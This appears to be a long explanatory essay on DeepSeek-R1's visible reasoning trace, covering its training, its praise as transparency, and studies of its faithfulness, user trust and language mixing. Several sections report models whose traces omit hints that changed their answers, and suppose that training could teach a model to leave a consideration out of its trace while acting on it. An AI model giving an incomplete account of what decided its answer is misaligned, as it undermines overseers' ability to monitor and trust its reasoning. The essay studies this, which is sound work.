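# DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning and its reception as transparency

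## What DeepSeek-R1 showed its users and why they praised it

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that its developers trained it to write out intermediate steps before it answers, whereas an ordinary chatbot starts its reply at once. These steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The trace can run from a few lines to several pages, and in it the model may set up the problem, try a method, find an error and begin again. Language models generate each word based on the text before it, so the trace can affect the answer, and answers to hard problems in mathematics or programming tend to be better when the model writes a trace first.

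R1 performed nearly as well as o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI, at a small fraction of the price. It also came with a free chat app that let anyone read its whole reasoning trace. OpenAI did not let users read o1's whole trace. In the last days of January, a surprising amount of the enthusiasm for R1 was about the trace rather than the answers.

### What OpenAI's o1 kept back

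A company that runs a reasoning model can show users the raw trace, a summarised trace, or only the answer. The raw trace is the text as the model wrote it, including wrong turns, and a summarised trace is a shorter or rewritten version. A summary can misreport the raw trace, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell when it does. OpenAI's summaries were "at times erroneous", according to TechCrunch's report *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025).

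o1, which OpenAI first released as a preview in September 2024, treated two groups of customers differently. People who used it in ChatGPT saw a summary. Developers who built it into their own software saw neither trace nor summary, although they paid for every token (a word or piece of a word) of the reasoning, as the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, in *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, pointed out. The summaries came as short captioned steps. In a sample that Software Litigation Consulting reproduced, the caption is "Revising the script", and two tidy sentences below it mention tweaks to the format of a data file. That is enough to learn what sort of work was under way and not enough to catch a mistake in it.

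OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, explains why the company hides the rest. If a trace is faithful (it reports what in fact determined the answer) and legible (a person can follow it), the company can monitor it, for instance for signs that the model is manipulating a user. For such monitoring to work, the model must be free to write its reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the trace to comply with company policy or to please users. But a trace without such training may contain things the company does not want users to see, so OpenAI decided to hide it. OpenAI concedes that this has disadvantages and says it tried to make up for them by teaching o1 to include useful ideas from the trace in the answer.

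In the same post, OpenAI also lists user experience and "competitive advantage" among its reasons, without explaining either. The programmer Simon Willison took the second to mean that rivals could train their own models on the reasoning OpenAI had paid to develop. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and raw traces are valuable for it. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison wrote that he was "not at all happy" with the decision. The monitoring argument is independent of the commercial argument, and it is conditional. OpenAI wrote that a trace lets people inspect the model's thinking, assuming the trace is faithful and legible, but did not show in the post that o1's traces were either.

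DeepSeek did not accept the commercial argument. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) put R1 under the permissive MIT licence and told developers they could use the model's outputs for distillation.

### What appeared on an R1 user's screen

Visitors to DeepSeek's website or app used R1 by switching on a mode called "DeepThink". *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, the English version of the press release published by Geopolitechs, calls it "Deep Thinking". The reasoning trace appeared on screen as the model generated it, before the answer, under a label such as "Thought for 55 seconds". Its tone was conversational. Software Litigation Consulting reproduced a long example and pointed out the many sentences that open with "Wait," or "Wait, no" or "But", but said it was hard to tell whether the model was really talking to itself.

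R1 was not the first reasoning model to show its trace. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story*, set it apart from earlier reasoning models in this respect, which was right about o1 but not about all of them. Alibaba's Qwen team had released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024, and Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, published some of its output. Asked how many times r appears in "strawberry", QwQ wrote at length, raised the possibility of a miscount near the end, numbered the ten letters, and settled on three. Asked for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, it generated text for 227 seconds before the result appeared. DeepSeek itself had put a smaller preview of R1 on the web that same month, with visible steps and a limit of 50 messages a day. *Reasoning Revealed*, a report on that preview, called the display more transparent but added that it might make the model easier to manipulate.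 Google followed on 19 December with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose reasoning was also fully visible, as Maginative's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* reported.

None of these models had many users. Willison ran QwQ from a 20-gigabyte download, and Google at first offered Flash Thinking only through its developer tools. Google later added it to its consumer app at no cost (*Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app*). DeepSeek's app, by contrast, had been out since 11 January, and it rose to the top of the download charts in the weekend after R1's release, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. It was getting around 300,000 downloads a day when it entered the American top ten, according to figures from the investor Olivia Moore in Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*. Anthropic's chatbot Claude had drawn about that many in a month. R1's reasoning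 trace was presumably the first that most of these new users had seen.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, describes the several rounds of training that produced the reasoning users read. DeepSeek first trained a predecessor, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. R1-Zero generated sixteen outputs for each question. Each earned a reward *r* for a correct final answer (a number that matched, code that passed its tests) and, with equal weight, for format, which meant placing the reasoning between two markers that separated it from the answer. The training then compared each output with its group by computing (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, and made the model more likely to produce outputs that scored above the average. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME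 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent and its traces grew much longer, but they were difficult to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with cold-start data, thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style. Reinforcement learning followed, with an added reward for keeping to one language, then training on selected examples that included ordinary writing tasks, and then a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness was scored on the final answer alone, but harmlessness was scored on the reasoning as well. R1's trace was therefore raw in the sense that nobody rewrote it after the model produced it, but DeepSeek had already trained its style and, to some degree, its content. OpenAI had ruled out such training for o1 because it thought this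 would spoil the trace for monitoring.

### The praise

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, advised, "Read the chain of thought. Leave the output." He meant this for questions he cared about and wanted to think through, rather than times when he wanted a quick answer. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, he rated the model's answers slightly below o1's but valued seeing the reasoning behind them. He argued that knowing how someone reached an answer gives a reader context for judging it. The reasoning also shows what the model missed, and lets the reader write a better prompt or develop a single thought further.

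Mowshowitz made a mistake in comparing the models' prices. R1 cost about a thirtieth as much as o1 per token, but he reduced that advantage to a factor of ten for people who want only the final answer, because R1's users also pay for the tokens in its reasoning trace. Users of o1 paid for its reasoning tokens too, but only R1 let users read them.

One exchange in his collection shows how R1's visible reasoning could be informative even when its answer was poor. The researcher Quintin Pope gave R1 an altered version of an old riddle. In the original, two gatekeepers guard two doors, one always lies, and the solver must find a question that works on either of them. Pope's version had "twin honest gatekeepers", so the solver need only ask which door is the right one. Pope reported that R1 "tragically fails". Another researcher, Alex Mallen, disagreed, saying the model had reasonably guessed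 that the user had mistyped the familiar riddle. Pope answered that his prompt ruled out a typo, since it described the gatekeepers as honest and also stated that they never lie. Mowshowitz pointed out that R1's text mentioned the difference from the original but attributed it to the user having "misheard". Overlooking the change and explaining it away are errors that call for different corrections, but both could produce the same wrong answer. Because R1's reasoning was visible, the three could use it as evidence in arguing about which error had occurred.

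The technology writer Ben Dickson made the most practical case for visible reasoning. For *Beyond benchmarks* he gave o1 and R1 the same tasks inside Perplexity, a search service that offered both models. In one test, an imaginary investor puts $140 into seven large technology companies, $20 each, on the first day of every month of 2024, and the model has to look up the prices and calculate the portfolio's current value. Both models failed. o1 gave prices for two dates and a formula, and concluded that the investor had made practically no return. R1 calculated as though the investor had bought only in January, but its trace showed that Perplexity's search component had never retrieved the monthly prices. The fault lay outside the model, and rewording the question would not have fixed it.

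Dickson then pasted the prices into a file and tried again. Both models failed again, and o1 suggested he do the sum in a spreadsheet. Dickson could see from R1's trace that the model had read the messy file correctly, worked through the monthly purchases and added up the holdings, but that a row recording a ten-for-one split of Nvidia's shares had thrown the calculation off. In his later account, TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1*, he still judged o1 slightly better at handling noisy data, but he considered R1 the better model for real applications because he could troubleshoot it.

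These are a few tests by one person, but the use they illustrate is robust because the trace only has to point the user to something they can check. If R1 writes in its trace that the monthly prices are missing, the user can go and look. This works even if the trace is an incomplete or inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer. The second test gives a reason to doubt that account, since *Beyond benchmarks* reports that R1 worked out a final value for the portfolio in its trace but left it out of the answer.

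Other readers liked how human the reasoning seemed. Android Authority's *I tried this cheap open source ChatGPT competitor, and I'm blown away* (2025) praised its "human-like reasoning", and Matthew Berman, who reviews AI models on YouTube, called its internal monologue the most human-like he had seen and "actually quite endearing". His example was a riddle that reviewers often give new models: there are three killers in a room, someone enters and kills one of them, and how many killers are left? The hasty answer is two, but the newcomer is now a killer as well, which makes three, or four if the dead one counts. Fair Observer's *DeepSeek and You Shall DeepFind* (2025) quotes parts of the trace, which opens with "Okay, let's try to figure it out". A later paragraph starts with "Hmm" and a proposal to go step by step, followed by interruptions such as "Wait, maybe…" and "Wait, let me visualize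 this." These second thoughts suit a riddle whose hasty answer is wrong, and Berman called the trace "perfect thinking". The Fair Observer column found the style endearing and good for teaching, and considered ChatGPT pedantic in comparison, though it also dryly defined "human-like" as a word for mechanical things that provoke human emotions.

BBC's *'DeepSeek moved me to tears'*, a February 2025 report on young Chinese people who used the app for emotional support, shows how strong those emotions could be. The woman in the headline wept over the app's replies, but another woman, from Hubei province, cried over R1's reasoning trace. She had asked whether she shared too much of her feelings with family and friends. In the trace, R1 first suggested that her view of herself as an over-sharer might stem from a deep desire for approval. It then planned a reply that would offer practical advice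 "while being empathetic" and might affirm her self-awareness. The reply did affirm it, and added a step-by-step framework for deciding whether anything needed to change. "When I read its thought process, I felt so moved that I cried," she wrote on the social network RedNote. She felt that the app really tried to understand her before it responded.

The trace is a little odd to cry over, since part of it is a plan for sounding kind, but people value evidence that someone has taken trouble over them, and the trace looked like such evidence. Nan Jia, a business professor who has studied AI and emotional support, told the BBC that chatbots can help people "feel heard", and seeing a paragraph about their own problem must add to that feeling. The feeling may not have been warranted, since DeepSeek deliberately chose a conversational style for the trace.

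Newton was interested in the visible reasoning as product design. He wrote that chatbots give users an empty box and leave them to discover by trial and error what the product can do. R1 partly addressed this problem, because its trace typically began by restating what the user seemed to want and what a good response would involve. Newton compared it to an assistant who explains their full understanding of a request before starting work. A user who sees that R1 has misread the request can stop and rephrase it. Newton thought the display might influence other firms as much as anything else DeepSeek had done, and OpenAI did begin to show more reasoning within weeks. (Newton disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, a competitor of both companies.) Jared Palmer of the software company Vercel said, in a remark that Willison reposted, that his team had been hiding parts of the output of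 v0, its own AI product, since September. After the reception of DeepSeek's app, he considered that a mistake, because full output feels faster and teaches people to write better prompts.

Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, went further and said that seeing the reasoning, including how earnest it was about what it might not know, raised users' trust "by quite a lot". No measurement supports this, and the download figures cannot provide one. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* lists the visible trace as one explanation for the app's success, along with the app being free, having no advertisements, running a good model, and being new and all over the news.

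### Reviewers who were not won over

Some reviewers judged R1 by its answers and were less excited. In *How does DeepSeek R1 really fare against OpenAI's best reasoning models* (2025), Ars Technica compared R1 with o1 and the more expensive o1 Pro on a series of prompts and could not name a winner. It found R1 competitive with the best paid models and liked its jokes, but marked it down for basic mistakes. When asked for ten numbers with at least 25 digits in total, R1 listed the digit counts as 3+3+4+3+3+3+3+3+4+4 and gave the sum as 36 instead of 33. The visible working was correct up to that last step, so readers could catch the error only by redoing the sum.

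Even Mowshowitz found the thinking itself comfortable, very normal and nothing special, and a game-theory puzzle he tried went badly. Some users disliked the mode entirely, complaining that it repeated itself at length and then stopped with a thin summary, which is a fair complaint from anyone who wanted an answer. Mowshowitz and Dickson both explained this technology professionally and had the time and inclination to read a model's reasoning, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how people with neither would react.

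The blogger Manas Saloi (2025) wrote in *Transparency paradox* that a visible trace both builds trust and undermines it. In Saloi's view, users trust R1 more because they believe they know how it arrived at its output, but they also see every bias and inconsistency along the way and can watch it censor itself over Tiananmen Square. If so, a raw trace gives people better grounds for trusting or distrusting a model, and whether they trust it will depend on what they ask.

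Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies planning and reasoning in language models, objected to the premise the others shared. He told Science News, for *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, that people do not really understand how such models work internally and had been too quick to anthropomorphise R1's outputs as thinking. The article connects this with R1's training. The format reward trains the model to write a "thought process" before every answer, in a humanlike tone and with remarks about where to check a step, and a user may easily conclude that this text reflects how the model reached the answer.

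## Whether the displayed reasoning was honest

The case for calling R1 transparent rests on three premises, which its admirers seldom separated:

1. The text on the screen is what the model wrote, and nobody has edited it.
2. The text reports what determined the answer.
3. Reading the text helps people judge whether the answer is right.

A reasoning trace can be unedited, accurate or understandable without being the other two. An unedited trace can leave out the consideration that settled the answer, and an accurate trace is of little use to a reader who can't follow or check it.

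### Who wrote the text

DeepSeek did not edit R1's traces, but it had edited the cold-start data that taught the model how a trace should sound. The supplement to the Nature version of the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (September 2025), describes the editing process. DeepSeek had R1-Zero write several traces for each of thousands of problems and kept the readable ones that ended in a correct answer. Human annotators rewrote traces in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then had a language model rewrite more traces, using the human rewrites as examples, and had people check the results.

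The rewriting made R1 more likely to write "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek calls its motive "primarily product-driven" and says users find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning resembles a person's train of thought. It concedes that such patterns "may elicit unwarranted trust from users", and says their vividness mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

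For some tasks that need little reasoning in the mathematical sense, such as writing or translation, DeepSeek prompted another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, to write a trace to go before the answer. The style rules asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting. DeepSeek considered it most important that the trace begin with who the user is, what situation they are in, and what they need, including needs they have not stated. That rule fairly describes the trace that made the woman from Hubei cry and the opening restatement that Newton admired as product design. Both readers were responding to something in the text, but it was there because DeepSeek had asked for it. DeepSeek calls these traces "artificial" but reports that they made the model interpret requests more precisely.

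Early admirers could have known part of this, because the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* disclosed that human annotators had post-processed R1-Zero's outputs and that the company had designed a "readable pattern" for the examples. But its section on the cold-start data lists only readability and better performance as advantages, and does not mention a product motive or a risk of misplaced trust. The Nature supplement added both eight months later, and the January 2026 revision includes the same account of the rewriting in an appendix.

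The harmlessness reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer, so it may also have affected what the traces contained. Such a reward could train a model to leave a consideration out of the trace while still acting on it.

On some political subjects, the app removed text after the model had produced it. When the BBC asked whether Taiwan was a sovereign nation, the app gave a full response that set out the views of Taipei and Beijing and called the issue complex and politically sensitive. It then replaced the response with an apology that the question was beyond its scope. A language model can't take back words it has already generated, so some other part of the app must have removed them. Anyone watching could at least see that a fuller response had existed, which an immediate refusal does not reveal. Most users who replied to the BBC said they had no interest in asking difficult political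 questions, so they would rarely have seen this.

### Whether the trace reported what decided the answer

Faithfulness is harder to check than editing, because nobody can simply read off why a model with hundreds of billions of parameters gave an answer. Researchers instead ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

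Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this test in the month of R1's release. One of their hints was that a Stanford professor thought the answer was, for example, D. They counted a trace as describing the hint's influence only if it made clear that the hint had changed the answer, and repeating the hint was not enough. When this hint changed R1's answer, the trace met that standard 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base, and 13 per cent for the best non-reasoning model they tested. In one example, R1 considered another name and then wrote that "the correct answer here is Cutlip according to the professor".

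Other hints gave lower figures. R1's traces acknowledged a long argument for one of the options 34 per cent of the time, and a black square that had marked the right option in earlier examples 25 per cent of the time. The figure was 6 per cent when the researchers inserted a wrong answer as though the model had already given it. It was close to zero for every model when the user objected and asked "Are you sure?", which is the only one of these hints that ordinary users often type. These figures may be slightly too low. The reasoning models switched to the hinted option in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of cases, but models also changed their answers 1 to 5 per cent of the time for no particular reason, so the hint may not have caused a few of the switches that the traces did not explain.

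Chua and Evans suggest that R1 did so much better than V3 because of the rewards used in training. Developers usually train ordinary chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores the whole output for how much people would like it. Such a model may score a smooth justification higher than an admission that a professor's opinion decided the answer. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o stand in for the reward model, it did rate the unfaithful versions higher. Most of R1's training rewarded correct answers regardless of the reasoning in the trace. If this explanation is right, the harmlessness reward is the part of R1's training most likely to have made its traces less faithful.

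In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested twelve reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint that always favoured a wrong option. One cited a professor, another told the model that it had chosen this option in an earlier conversation, and a third presented the answer as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. The hints swayed R1 41.2 per cent of the time on average, the second-highest rate of the twelve. When they did, its traces acknowledged the hint in 74.8 per cent of cases, as scored by a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The figure was 94.8 per cent under a procedure that first searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgement.

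Young also reports that an earlier Anthropic study, using the same six categories of hint, found that R1 acknowledged the hints only 39 per cent of the time and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent. Young attributes the difference between the two studies' results to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Because the results range from 39 to 94.8 per cent, none of them can be taken as R1's general rate of honesty. They do support treating a mention of an influence in R1's trace as decent evidence that it affected the answer, and the lack of a mention as only weak evidence that it didn't. Even on Young's stricter scoring, a quarter of the traces left out a hint that had changed the answer.

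Traces also acknowledge some kinds of influence more often than others. Across all twelve models, Young found acknowledgement in 79.4 per cent of cases when the hint involved unauthorised access, 53.9 per cent when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5 per cent when it was the model's supposed earlier answer. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that its traces acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Flagrant rule-breaking therefore tends to appear in the trace, while deference and consistency with an earlier answer often do not, though they are likelier to matter in an everyday chat.

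One of Young's comparisons supports showing the trace anyway. A rougher keyword count found references to the hint in 95.5 per cent of R1's traces but only 72.5 per cent of its final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0 per cent and zero. People who see only the final answers therefore miss all of these references from OpenAI's model and some of them from R1.

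All this assumes that the trace affects the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *From Reasoning to Answer*, mainly on three small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They made the models skip their reasoning by inserting a line saying that the thinking was already finished. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was higher with the reasoning left in, by about 10 per cent for the small models and about 5 per cent for the full R1. Altering the small models' internal activity at key words of the trace could also flip the answer. So the trace does affect the answer, at least in mathematics, but the full R1 gained very little from it on a set of everyday queries. R1 might have given much the same advice on a question like the one from Hubei without writing the paragraph that moved her.

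Training can weaken the link further. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut traces off after each token *k* and recorded the probability *p*ₖ that the model then gave to its eventual answer. They compared this with *p*ₜ, the probability after the whole trace of *T* tokens, and averaged the differences:

causal importance = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ)

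JS stands for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A result near zero means the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen series with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome, much as DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. Causal importance fell on 19 of 40 tasks, but it rose substantially when they first trained the model on a few good example traces. DeepSeek's cold-start data were such examples, so the step that made R1's traces sound human may also have made its answers depend more on them. This is a guess, since Yu and colleagues did not test R1.

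A trace can be unfaithful even if it strongly influences the answer. For example, R1's reasoning can lead it step by step to the option the professor favoured without mentioning the professor.

### Whether the trace helped readers judge the answer

Dickson could check what he read in R1's trace. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied what happens when people can't. (Kambhampati had already objected to treating R1's output as thinking, so he was not neutral.) They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight of R1's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five versions of the display.

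| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the abstract, reasoning traces increase acceptance "regardless of their correctness", but the results don't show this for the raw trace. People who saw it accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more of the wrong ones, and their judgements were correct 60.4 per cent of the time, against 53.8 per cent. This is very modest support for the idea that reading the trace helps, because each percentage in the table rests on about a hundred judgements, and people who saw the trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People who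 saw arguments for and against the answer were just as accurate overall as those who saw the trace, and accepted fewer wrong answers.

Participants in the study said that R1's trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 56.5 per cent of cases. In those cases they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers, but their judgement was correct only 55.8 per cent of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted far fewer answers, and their judgement was correct 66.7 per cent of the time. Because the participants sorted themselves into these groups, the comparison can't prove that a convincing trace misleads people, but it does suggest that finding a trace helpful is a poor sign that the answer is right. Participants gave a higher rating, 83.0 per cent, to the one-sided argument for the answer, even though a different model had written it afterwards and it could not have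 been a record of R1's reasoning.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether readers notice flaws in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 people read a model's moral judgement of a scene and a chain of reasoning, in which the researchers had usually planted an error. The chains came from GPT-4V and were far tidier than R1's. Readers reported an error in 69.0 per cent of chains that contradicted themselves and 66.3 per cent of those with invented details, but in only 39.4 per cent of chains that skipped a necessary step. Of readers given a sound chain, 15.5 per cent also reported an error. The hint experiments also detected omissions in R1's traces. If the result carries over to R1, readers are least likely to catch the kind of unfaithfulness that its traces are most likely to contain.

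Confident wording, such as "without doubt", cut the odds that a reader would report an error by roughly 40 per cent compared with neutral wording, but did not change readers' stated trust in the system. This may favour R1, because a trace full of "Wait" and "Hmm" presumably does not have this effect. Garry Tan said that R1's earnestness about what it might not know had raised his and others' trust. That may be fairly harmless, as long as the hesitation in the text corresponds to real uncertainty in the model.

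Other experiments are less encouraging. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave people AI suggestions in tutoring tasks and found that adding written reasoning made them significantly more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. In a small preliminary study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in reasoning traces fell back on web searches and their own knowledge. Conversations like those the BBC described contain little that can be checked, and *Watching AI Think* (2026) notes that researchers know less about how displayed reasoning works in emotionally sensitive settings.

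### A visible trace and a transparent company

DeepSeek made most of these tests possible by publishing R1's weights and letting anyone collect raw traces. Palod and colleagues chose R1 because the closed reasoning models did not give them that access. But DeepSeek disclosed little about its training data. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published in December 2025, lists the company as meeting four of the first fifteen indicators, all of which concern training data.

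Two of the four points were for explaining the source and purpose of DeepSeek's synthetic data, and Stanford CRFM cites the paper's passage on R1's cold-start data as evidence. DeepSeek scored zero on the source of its human-made data, the instructions it gave the people who produced them, and those people's pay, location and protections. Annotators helped give R1's reasoning the voice that users found honest. DeepSeek has published the style rules it gave its models, but not its instructions to the annotators.

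## Language mixing and rambling in the displayed reasoning

R1's reasoning was sometimes less readable than its admirers suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz, who recommended reading the reasoning trace and skipping the output, gave R1 a game theory puzzle. Three people each announce an integer, and the winner is the person with the smallest number that no one else chose. If all three choose the same number, the winner is drawn at random. The task is to find the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Another user had reported that R1 solved the puzzle where o1 Pro failed three times, and Mowshowitz wanted to see how.

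In the trace, R1 often wrote "wait", got steps wrong and overcomplicated the problem. It checked its answers, found them wrong and continued by trial and error. It tried assuming, without giving a reason, that the probability of choosing a number falls exponentially, and got stuck. It wrote briefly in Chinese and then gave a wrong answer. When Mowshowitz pointed out the mistake, R1 repeated the same failed approaches and reached the same answer. Its third attempt was guesswork.

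The exponential assumption was right. If the integers start at 1, there is an equilibrium in which each player chooses 1 half of the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. Someone who plays 1 against two such opponents wins outright if both avoid it (probability 1/4) and has a one-in-three chance of winning if both also choose it (1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12), for a total of 1/3. Every other number also wins with probability 1/3, so nobody gains by switching. R1's trace contained the right form of solution, which R1 couldn't use but a reader who knew some game theory could have.

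### Why R1 mixed languages

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese much more noticeably, by DeepSeek's account. Its base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages, which *DeepSeek-R1* gives as the likely cause. The reward covered only the answer and the format, so a trace could drift into Chinese and back at no cost. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

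If the question was in English and 180 of the trace's 200 words were English, the language reward was 180/200 = 0.90. DeepSeek added this directly to the other rewards. In mathematics, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so a correct answer after this mixed trace (1 + 0.90) scored higher than a wrong answer after a trace entirely in English (0 + 1.00). But training compared each output with others for the same question, and when all of them were correct and properly formatted, their rewards differed only by language.

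DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that it had distilled from R1. The model's language consistency got steadily worse during reinforcement learning without the reward and remained stable with it. With the reward, math scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, cite this as evidence that discouraging language mixing made R1 less accurate. A slight drop on one kind of task in a much smaller model is too little evidence for that claim.

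The reward did not end the mixing. DeepSeek concedes that R1 may reason, and even answer, in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. Li and colleagues gave R1 the same 500 mathematics problems in English and Chinese. It never switched language on the English versions, but switched at least once on 27.1 per cent of the Chinese ones. R1-Zero switched on only 10.9 per cent, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may arise because they generated text by always taking the most probable next token. The share of tokens in the wrong language fits DeepSeek's account better, at 0.82 per cent for R1-Zero and 0.38 per cent for R1. DeepSeek's reward depends on the proportion of foreign words, not the number of switches, so R1 could earn nearly all of it while still using an occasional English term.

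Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested R1 and other reasoning models across 15 languages in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*. Mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and it increased with difficulty. An English speaker asking an ordinary question would therefore rarely have seen any Chinese, while Mowshowitz's puzzle was the sort of question most likely to produce it.

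OpenAI's o1 also mixed languages in its reasoning. Gizmodo collected complaints from users in January 2025. One user, whose conversation had contained no Chinese, asked, "Why did o1 pro randomly start thinking in Chinese?" TechSpot quoted several explanations. Ted Xiao, who had seen models switch languages in the middle of hard problems, pointed to the outside firms that supply AI companies with expert reasoning data. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, said that a model doesn't know that languages are different and that "It's all just text to it". Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI thought nobody could back up such observations about such an opaque system, according to an extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* (2025).

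Models with published weights are easier to investigate. Li and colleagues found that a small one mixed languages more as reinforcement learning went on. Its mixed-language answers were more often correct than its single-language answers to the same question, so the training reinforced the mixing. Many switches in traces from Alibaba's QwQ had an obvious use. For example, QwQ used the English word "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence, where it is less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives and takes one token instead of two. QwQ also switched languages completely when it was stuck, and often still failed, much as R1 did on Mowshowitz's puzzle.

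Some language switches were malfunctions. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, hid a sentence about a user's mood in a text of 120,000 tokens and asked R1 what affected that mood most. In one case R1 broke off mid-sentence, explained a Java programming pattern in Chinese, and stopped without answering the question.

### Why R1 rambled

DeepSeek asked three experts to list words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and counted them in R1-Zero's output during training. The count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment", after a trace in which R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and restarted its algebra. But traces grew longer throughout training, so part of the increase may just reflect length. DeepSeek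 also doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, close to the spike, and reports that response length jumped at that point.

Mowshowitz had a less flattering explanation for all the checking. He had seen R1 solve a version of the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens some of the losing doors and the contestant may then change their choice. In this version, the host opened three of seven doors. R1 got it right but constantly second-guessed itself. He inferred that R1 often makes elementary mistakes on such problems and that training had therefore reinforced the checking. This seems plausible to me, because the reward favoured anything that led to more correct answers, however tedious to read.

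DeepSeek admits that R1 overthinks simple questions, even though its training data included deliberately short reasoning traces for sums such as 5 + 4.

Marjanović and colleagues studied this behaviour in 400 traces. R1 typically restates the problem, works through it to a first answer, and then reconsiders that answer in one or more further cycles before settling. Some cycles try a new approach, but many re-examine something R1 has already checked, which the researchers call rumination. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and R1 had to find the total. It found the answer, three, and then went back three times over what "half that much" might refer to. In a harder problem, eight people sit at a round table and three of them must sit together. R1 reached the correct answer of 720 early on, but it also arrived at 240 and 480 and was still reasoning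 in its twentieth cycle.

To test whether longer reasoning helped, researchers had R1 answer each of 30 competition problems 50 times and sorted the traces by length. Accuracy tended to rise with length and then fall, peaking at different lengths for different problems. Multiplication showed the same pattern for numbers of seven to eleven digits, while R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed above twelve. Wrong traces were also longer on average than correct ones. This doesn't prove that length causes errors, since a trace may be long because R1 made an early mistake and couldn't recover. But in some cases R1 found the right answer, wrongly rejected it while checking, and gave another.

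In a separate test on grade-school mathematics, R1's reasoning traces averaged 1,388 tokens. Marjanović and colleagues found that they could save nearly half the tokens, with little loss of accuracy, by cutting the traces off early and making R1 answer.

### What it costs to keep to one language

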